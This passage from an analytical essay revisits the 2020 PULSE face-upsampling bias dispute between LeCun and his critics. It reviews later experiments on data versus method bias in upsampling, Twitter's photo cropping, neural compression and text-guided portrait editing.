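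Vincent also quotes LeCun's view that bias is more serious "in a deployed product than in an academic paper", and paraphrases it in his own words as "let's not worry too much about this particular example". LeCun had compared the harm in the two settings, and he told someone on Twitter that he was explaining the cause so that people could fix it.

Raji told Vincent that "the negligence of not testing for this situation is astounding", and that people of colour are not "edge cases" for authors to forget. She also said she could not understand how LeCun, who ran an industry lab that regularly tries to turn research into products, failed to acknowledge that research sets norms for engineers. LeCun replied that he had "absolutely never, ever said or even hinted" that research plays no such role, and mentioned the fairness and safety groups he had helped set up.

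Both statements can be true, since LeCun had not denied that research sets norms and Raji's complaint was that he had left it out. The groups he helped found are evidence that he cared about the subject, but they don't settle her point about who should test what.

Raji has a good case on negligence. Stinson calls people negligent if they are unaware of a risk but should have known about it. By 2020 Gebru and Buolamwini's study was well known, and StyleGAN's creators had acknowledged in print that their photo collection was biased. The PULSE researchers were undergraduates following their field's usual practice, so others share the blame, but they still bear some of it.

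Vincent adds his own example to the technical argument, a hypothetical dataset of faces that accurately matches the UK population. It would be mostly white, and a system trained on it "would perform better on white faces than non-white faces". He cites no test, and the outcome is less certain than he makes it sound. A classifier needs enough examples of each group, and a group that makes up 4% of a very large dataset may have enough. His claim is stronger for a generator like StyleGAN, which reproduces the mix of its training photos. The example shows that "biased data" is ambiguous, because data can represent a country perfectly and still be wrong for a system that has to work for each person in it.

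Marda objected that better data would not address the main problem. In the tweet Vincent quotes, Marda calls for "a fundamental reconsideration of the institutions and individuals" that build and deploy such tools. Gebru meant something similar by harms. A face-recognition system that worked equally well on everyone could still help the police watch some neighbourhoods more than others.

### Did a lack of diversity cause the oversight?

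Raji said the missing test "likely reflects the lack of diversity" among the people who get to build such systems. Vincent was blunter, writing that training data often skew towards white men and that "not coincidentally, it's white men who dominate AI research". Neither offered evidence linking this lack of diversity to PULSE.

Menon's account that PULSE turned his own face white makes the simple version of the claim hard to defend. If he tried PULSE on himself before publication, he noticed the problem and it still didn't get into the paper. If he tried it only afterwards, having him on the team hadn't led anyone to run the test earlier. But Raji was talking about the whole field, and one team's experience can't refute that. A more diverse field might have stopped using a benchmark that was nine-tenths white years earlier.

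*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) refers to a growing body of scholarship suggesting that homogeneous teams are more likely to overlook harm to marginalised groups. But Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues got mixed results from an experiment in *Biased Programmers?* (2020). They had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict people's maths scores from job application details. They randomly gave some engineers skewed training data and others sound data. The skewed data caused most of the bias, and the researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs.

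Averaging predictions from a man's program and a woman's did give better results than averaging those from two men's, because the men's programs tended to make the same errors.

Only about 5% of the engineers, some 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to say much about them. The experiment also gave everyone the same task, so it didn't test Raji's claim, which was about who would think to check a face program on dark-skinned people. An experiment on that would have to let the engineers choose their own tests.

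### Later statements

Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said the company had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation, as Kahn (2020) reports in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*.

Vincent wrote about this in an April 2021 article, which Low (2021) reposted as *Google Has Ruined Its Reputation With AI Researchers. Is the Damage Irreparable?* The article described academics who were refusing Google's money. Raji told him that she had given up on a career in industry, where researchers are "beholden to leadership caring about these issues". This complicates her argument from June 2020, because if research sets the norms and companies employ many of the researchers, someone has to protect those who report faults. In May, Vincent returned to the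 departure in The Verge's *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O*, which discussed the company's silence about it at its developer conference.

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, according to Brown University's *2026 Lemley Lecture Featuring AI Pioneer Yann LeCun* (2026). French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he still talks about bias, but in a different sense: at the VivaTech fair, he argued that every AI model carries implicit bias, as every newspaper does. He proposed having many different models, whereas in 2020 he proposed balancing the training data. Gebru's book, *Deep Unlearning*, part memoir and part manifesto, is due in February 2027. Neither seems to have returned to the PULSE case in 2025 or 2026.

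## Experiments on data and method, 2021 to 2026

The year after the Obama image, *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) compared PULSE with a method that draws matching pictures according to their probability. The main test used cats and dogs because people rarely disagree about which is which, whereas racial categories have no sharp borders.

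### Cats and dogs

The researchers trained StyleGAN2, a later version of the generator in PULSE, on three sets of cat and dog photos that were 20%, 50% and 80% cats. They then shrank other photos to between 1×1 and 8×8 pixels, upsampled them, and used a classifier to count how many animals had changed species. For the generators trained on the 20% and 80% sets, the test photos had the same mix of cats and dogs as the training photos.

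They upsampled every photo both with PULSE and with posterior sampling, which picks at random among the images that could have produced the input, giving each a chance equal to its probability. In practice, the program starts from random numbers and repeats a small step many times:

x ← x + γ ∇log *p*(x | y) + √(2γ) ξ

Here y is the small input picture, x is the list of numbers the generator uses to make its current attempt, and γ sets the size of the step. The middle term moves x towards lists that are more probable given the input. The last term adds fresh random noise, ξ. Without it, the program would tend to settle on a most probable answer.

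These are the errors for 8×8 inputs:

| Training pictures | Method | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | PULSE | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| 20% cats | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 123 of 125 (98%) |
| 80% cats | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 (14%) | 94 of 125 (75%) |
| 50% cats | PULSE | 160 of 500 (32%) | 179 of 500 (36%) |
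| 50% cats | Posterior sampling | 119 of 500 (24%) | 146 of 500 (29%) |

The PULSE rows show LeCun's Senegal example tested on animals, and the results matched his prediction. When the majority in the training pictures changed from dogs to cats, PULSE's errors moved almost entirely from cats to dogs. With balanced training pictures, the errors were roughly even, except for one-pixel inputs, where PULSE got 319 of 500 cats and 183 of 500 dogs wrong.

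His critics were right too, because the method made a large difference with the same generator. When the generator was trained on data that was 20% cats, PULSE produced only 34 cats among its 625 pictures, or about 5%, while posterior sampling produced 114, or 18%. Of 200 pictures drawn at random from the generator, 60 were cats, so the shortage came from PULSE's search, which made the minority rarer than it was in the data.

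For cats, better data helped more than a better method. Balancing the training pictures cut PULSE's error rate from 81% to 32%, while switching to posterior sampling on the skewed pictures cut it only to 56%. Doing both cut it to 24%.

On the mostly-dog test, posterior sampling made more errors in total than PULSE, 129 against 111. A program that ignored the input and always drew a dog would have made 125.

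### Why the likeliest answer is always a dog

Jalal and colleagues explain with a short calculation why accuracy and fair treatment come apart. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that the inputs are so blurry that even the most catlike one is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this input shows a dog is

(0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

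For every other input, the probability of a dog is even higher. A method that always picks the more likely answer will therefore never show a cat. It gets every cat wrong, but no other method makes fewer errors overall. A method that samples shows a cat up to a third of the time.

If half the animals are cats, the same input has a 2/3 probability of coming from a cat, so the method that picks the more likely answer produces a cat. Changing either the data or the method would therefore have produced some cats.

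PULSE doesn't calculate probabilities, so the example describes it only loosely. With one-pixel inputs and the mostly-dog generator, it turned 58 dogs into cats, which a method that always picks the most likely answer would never do.

The researchers also upsampled Obama's face and several others. Posterior sampling preserved their features better than PULSE did, but the two methods used different generators, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the generator.

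### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Any method will make some errors on blurry inputs, and it isn't obvious how those errors should be distributed among groups. One reasonable requirement is an equal error rate for every group. Another is that the outputs match the population, so that if a fifth of the inputs are cats, a fifth of the outputs are too. Jalal and colleagues prove that no method can meet both requirements when one group makes up more than half of the population and the inputs don't always distinguish it from the others.

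If a method gets 10% of 800 dogs and 10% of 200 cats wrong, 80 dogs become cats and 20 cats become dogs, leaving 260 cats in the output instead of 200. To keep the number at 200, the method must make as many errors in one direction as in the other. With 40 errors each way, for example, it gets 5% of the dogs and 20% of the cats wrong.

Posterior sampling matches the population's proportions, so the minority has the higher error rate. In the table, the rate is 56% for cats and 12% for dogs. The researchers list this among the limitations. Even if a program turned as many white users Black as Black users white, a Black user could still face a risk several times higher than a white user's.

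Giving rare groups more weight can equalise the rates, but someone then has to decide what the groups are. Suppose a program is right for 80% of white people, 80% of South Asians and 80% of East Asians, and some of its errors turn South Asians into East Asians. If all Asians are counted as one group, those outputs are no longer errors, so Asians have a higher success rate than white people. The researchers prove that equal rates can't hold under both groupings if the inputs don't fully distinguish South Asians from East Asians. Posterior sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't use groups.

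This result comes closer than any other on upsampling to Gebru's objection that harm is about more than dataset bias. When the input is ambiguous, people have to choose which kind of unfairness to accept, and neither better data nor a better algorithm removes the need to choose.

### Twitter's cropping algorithm

Always taking the top answer also caused trouble in Twitter's photo cropping. Twitter used to crop large photos around the point its software scored as most likely to draw the eye. In autumn 2020, users complained that the crops favored white faces over Black ones.

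In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, three Twitter researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), joined celebrity photos in pairs and recorded which face had the top-scoring point, using 10,000 pairs for each combination of groups. The software strongly favoured women over men and, to a smaller degree, white people over Black people. It chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time.

Twitter's researchers named one contributing factor in its image-cropping bias "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for choosing whatever scores highest. The people in a group photo often have nearly equal scores, but the crop always goes to the highest, so a trivial difference decides who appears in everyone's feed. The researchers suggested sampling as one possible fix, as Jalal and colleagues did for upsampling, or letting users choose the crop.

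The racial preference also depended on what else was in the picture. When the software scored each photo separately, it favoured Black men over white men. Yee and colleagues speculated that light skin had stood out against the dark backgrounds common in the photos.

Vincent's August 2021 article in The Verge, *Twitter’s photo-cropping algorithm prefers young, beautiful, and light-skinned faces*, covered a contest to find bias in Twitter's cropping software. Twitter had switched off automatic cropping that March and then opened the contest to outsiders. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, generated faces with StyleGAN2, varied their skin colour, slimness and femininity, and checked which versions the software favoured. Other entrants found that the software disadvantaged people with white or grey hair and favoured English text over Arabic.

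Kulynych's evidence was better than what Vincent had for his PULSE article, because Kulynych varied the faces systematically instead of collecting striking examples. Vincent wrote that the contest confirmed the users' earlier findings. That is fair for light skin, but he gave no effect sizes and didn't mention Twitter's own study, which had found a smaller effect for race than for gender.

He concluded that companies can fight bias by opening their systems to outside scrutiny, and contrasted Twitter with Amazon, which had attacked researchers who found bias in its face recognition. The contest supports his conclusion. Outsiders couldn't have run such a test on Google Photos because the label was gone.

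In a later post for The Verge, Vincent shared Bloomberg's analysis of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program. Its pictures of people in higher-paying jobs disproportionately showed white men, and he stressed that the program amplified social biases as well as reflecting them. PULSE had similarly amplified an imbalance when a group that made up a fifth of its training pictures made up only a twentieth of its output.

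### Five methods and two sets of faces

*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* extended the comparison of data and method to human faces. The researchers trained five upsampling methods on FairFace, which has about 87,000 training photos split roughly evenly among seven racial categories. They trained the same methods again on about 20,000 of those photos, selected so that more than 80% were of white people, as in common face datasets.

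Each method then enlarged 1,400 test faces, 200 per category, from 16×16 to 128×128 pixels. The race reconstruction error is the share of enlarged faces that a classifier puts in a different racial category from the original. A program that always drew a white face would have an error of 0.86.

| Method | Mostly white training photos | Balanced training photos |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.65 | 0.59 |
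| pSp | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| fair-pSp | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| DDRM | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The pSp method uses a trained network to convert the small picture directly into StyleGAN's lists of numbers, without a search. Fair-pSp adds training steps meant to make it treat groups alike. DDRM is a diffusion method, which builds a picture by removing noise in stages.

LeCun's claim fits DDRM very well, since balanced photos nearly halved its error. It fits PULSE, the program he was talking about, much less well, because PULSE did worse with balanced photos than posterior sampling did with mostly white ones.

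However, these figures are averages over all groups, and LeCun's claim was about who suffers from the errors. Training PULSE on balanced data spread its errors more evenly across groups, though it did not make them much rarer. On the researchers' measure of inequality between groups, where zero means equal rates, PULSE's score fell from 0.34 to 0.12.

A further test used inputs with practically no racial information. The researchers averaged all the test faces in each category, shrank each average to 4×4 pixels, and had the randomized methods enlarge it 100 times. When PULSE was trained on mostly white photos, the classifier labelled almost all of its faces white. After balanced training, none of PULSE's faces were labelled white and nearly all were labelled Southeast Asian or Latino, while posterior sampling and DDRM came close to an even spread, apart from a shortage of Black faces.

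This result is the hardest to explain by the data alone, because PULSE's output was badly skewed even though the training photos were balanced. It also suggests that PULSE has no built-in preference for white faces. The search seems to favour some region of the generator's possible outputs, and the training photos affect which faces are there.

No method passed the researchers' statistical tests of fairness, even after balanced training. These tests detect whether groups differ by more than chance would explain, so a method can fail even when the difference is small. DDRM still failed after its inequality score fell from 0.70 to 0.05.

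The balanced training set was more than four times as large as the other, so some of the improvement may have come from having more photos. A balanced set of 20,000 photos would have settled this. The race classifier is only about 71% accurate on FairFace. The researchers used only test photos that it had labelled correctly, but it could still mislabel the upsampled versions.

### Compression and portrait editing, 2025 and 2026

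Later work showed that a dataset balanced by race can still be unbalanced in important ways. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied neural compression, in which one network reduces a photo to very little data and another rebuilds it. As with PULSE, the rebuilt face has to include details that the data no longer determine. In all nine models they tested, African faces lost their original skin type much more often than other faces under heavy compression, typically by becoming lighter. The usual measures of image quality did not reveal this because they were nearly the same for every group.

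Training on one racially balanced dataset reduced the bias at moderate compression. Training on FairFace, which is also balanced, didn't help and sometimes made the bias worse. A model trained only on African faces still lightened some of them. The bias became small only when the researchers limited the training data to African faces with the darkest of six skin types.

They suggest that a model trained on too little data fits the majority within each group. In a collection with skin-type labels, 58% of the African faces had the second-darkest type and 39% the darkest. If they are right, the data matter a great deal, as LeCun said, but his remedy of equalising the categories works only if the categories are the right ones.

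People who looked at the compressed pictures confirmed that the faces had changed, and their ability to identify the original skin type of African faces dropped by 32%. The automatic classifier did even worse, partly because of blur. When Qiu and colleagues only blurred the original photos, the classifier moved more than 30% of African faces to a skin type rare in their group, compared with at most 6% of other faces. This is a reason to be careful with the 2024 benchmark too, since it relied on a classifier and some of its methods produced blurry faces.

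Newer image editors start from a sharp portrait and a written instruction, so missing pixels can't explain a change of skin colour. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three such editors 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial categories, two genders and six age groups. Each editor carried out 20 instructions per portrait, such as presenting the person as a senior executive, for a total of 5,040 pictures. No instruction mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

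Two AI models compared the edited images with the originals and detected lighter skin in 72–75% of edits of Indian and Black people, compared with 44% for white people. The editors also appeared to change the person's race in 14% of edits of Indian people and 1% of edits of white people.

Thirty human raters checked a sample of 500 of these edits and also found a significant difference between racial groups, but they saw less lightening overall. On a scale where 3 means no change, their averages for the three editors were between 3.18 and 3.22, while the AI models' averages for the same pictures were between 3.46 and 3.64. The direction of the bias is therefore better established than the percentages, which also come from only 12 portraits per racial category.

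*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), a larger study, reports little or no skin-tone bias in how well most models carried out most requested edits. But the models also made unrequested changes, and on one of the study's two celebrity datasets, every model did this most to dark-skinned men. These results are compatible with those of the smaller study, where the lighter skin in the portraits was also an unrequested change.

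Seo and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the editors by putting a description of the person's visible features, such as skin tone and hair, before the instruction. For the editor that had changed race the most, this lowered the race-change score on a five-point scale by 1.48 points for Black portraits but only 0.06 for white ones. It also weakened the requested edits by 0.43 points on average. The researchers object to relying on users to write these descriptions, because the people whose faces the editor alters most would have to do the most work.

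They don't claim to know whether the lightening comes from the training data, the architecture or the way the editors generate pictures. To find out, someone would have to retrain an editor, changing one of these at a time, as Jalal and colleagues did with pictures of cats and dogs. That would be expensive, since each of the three editors has 19 to 32 billion parameters.
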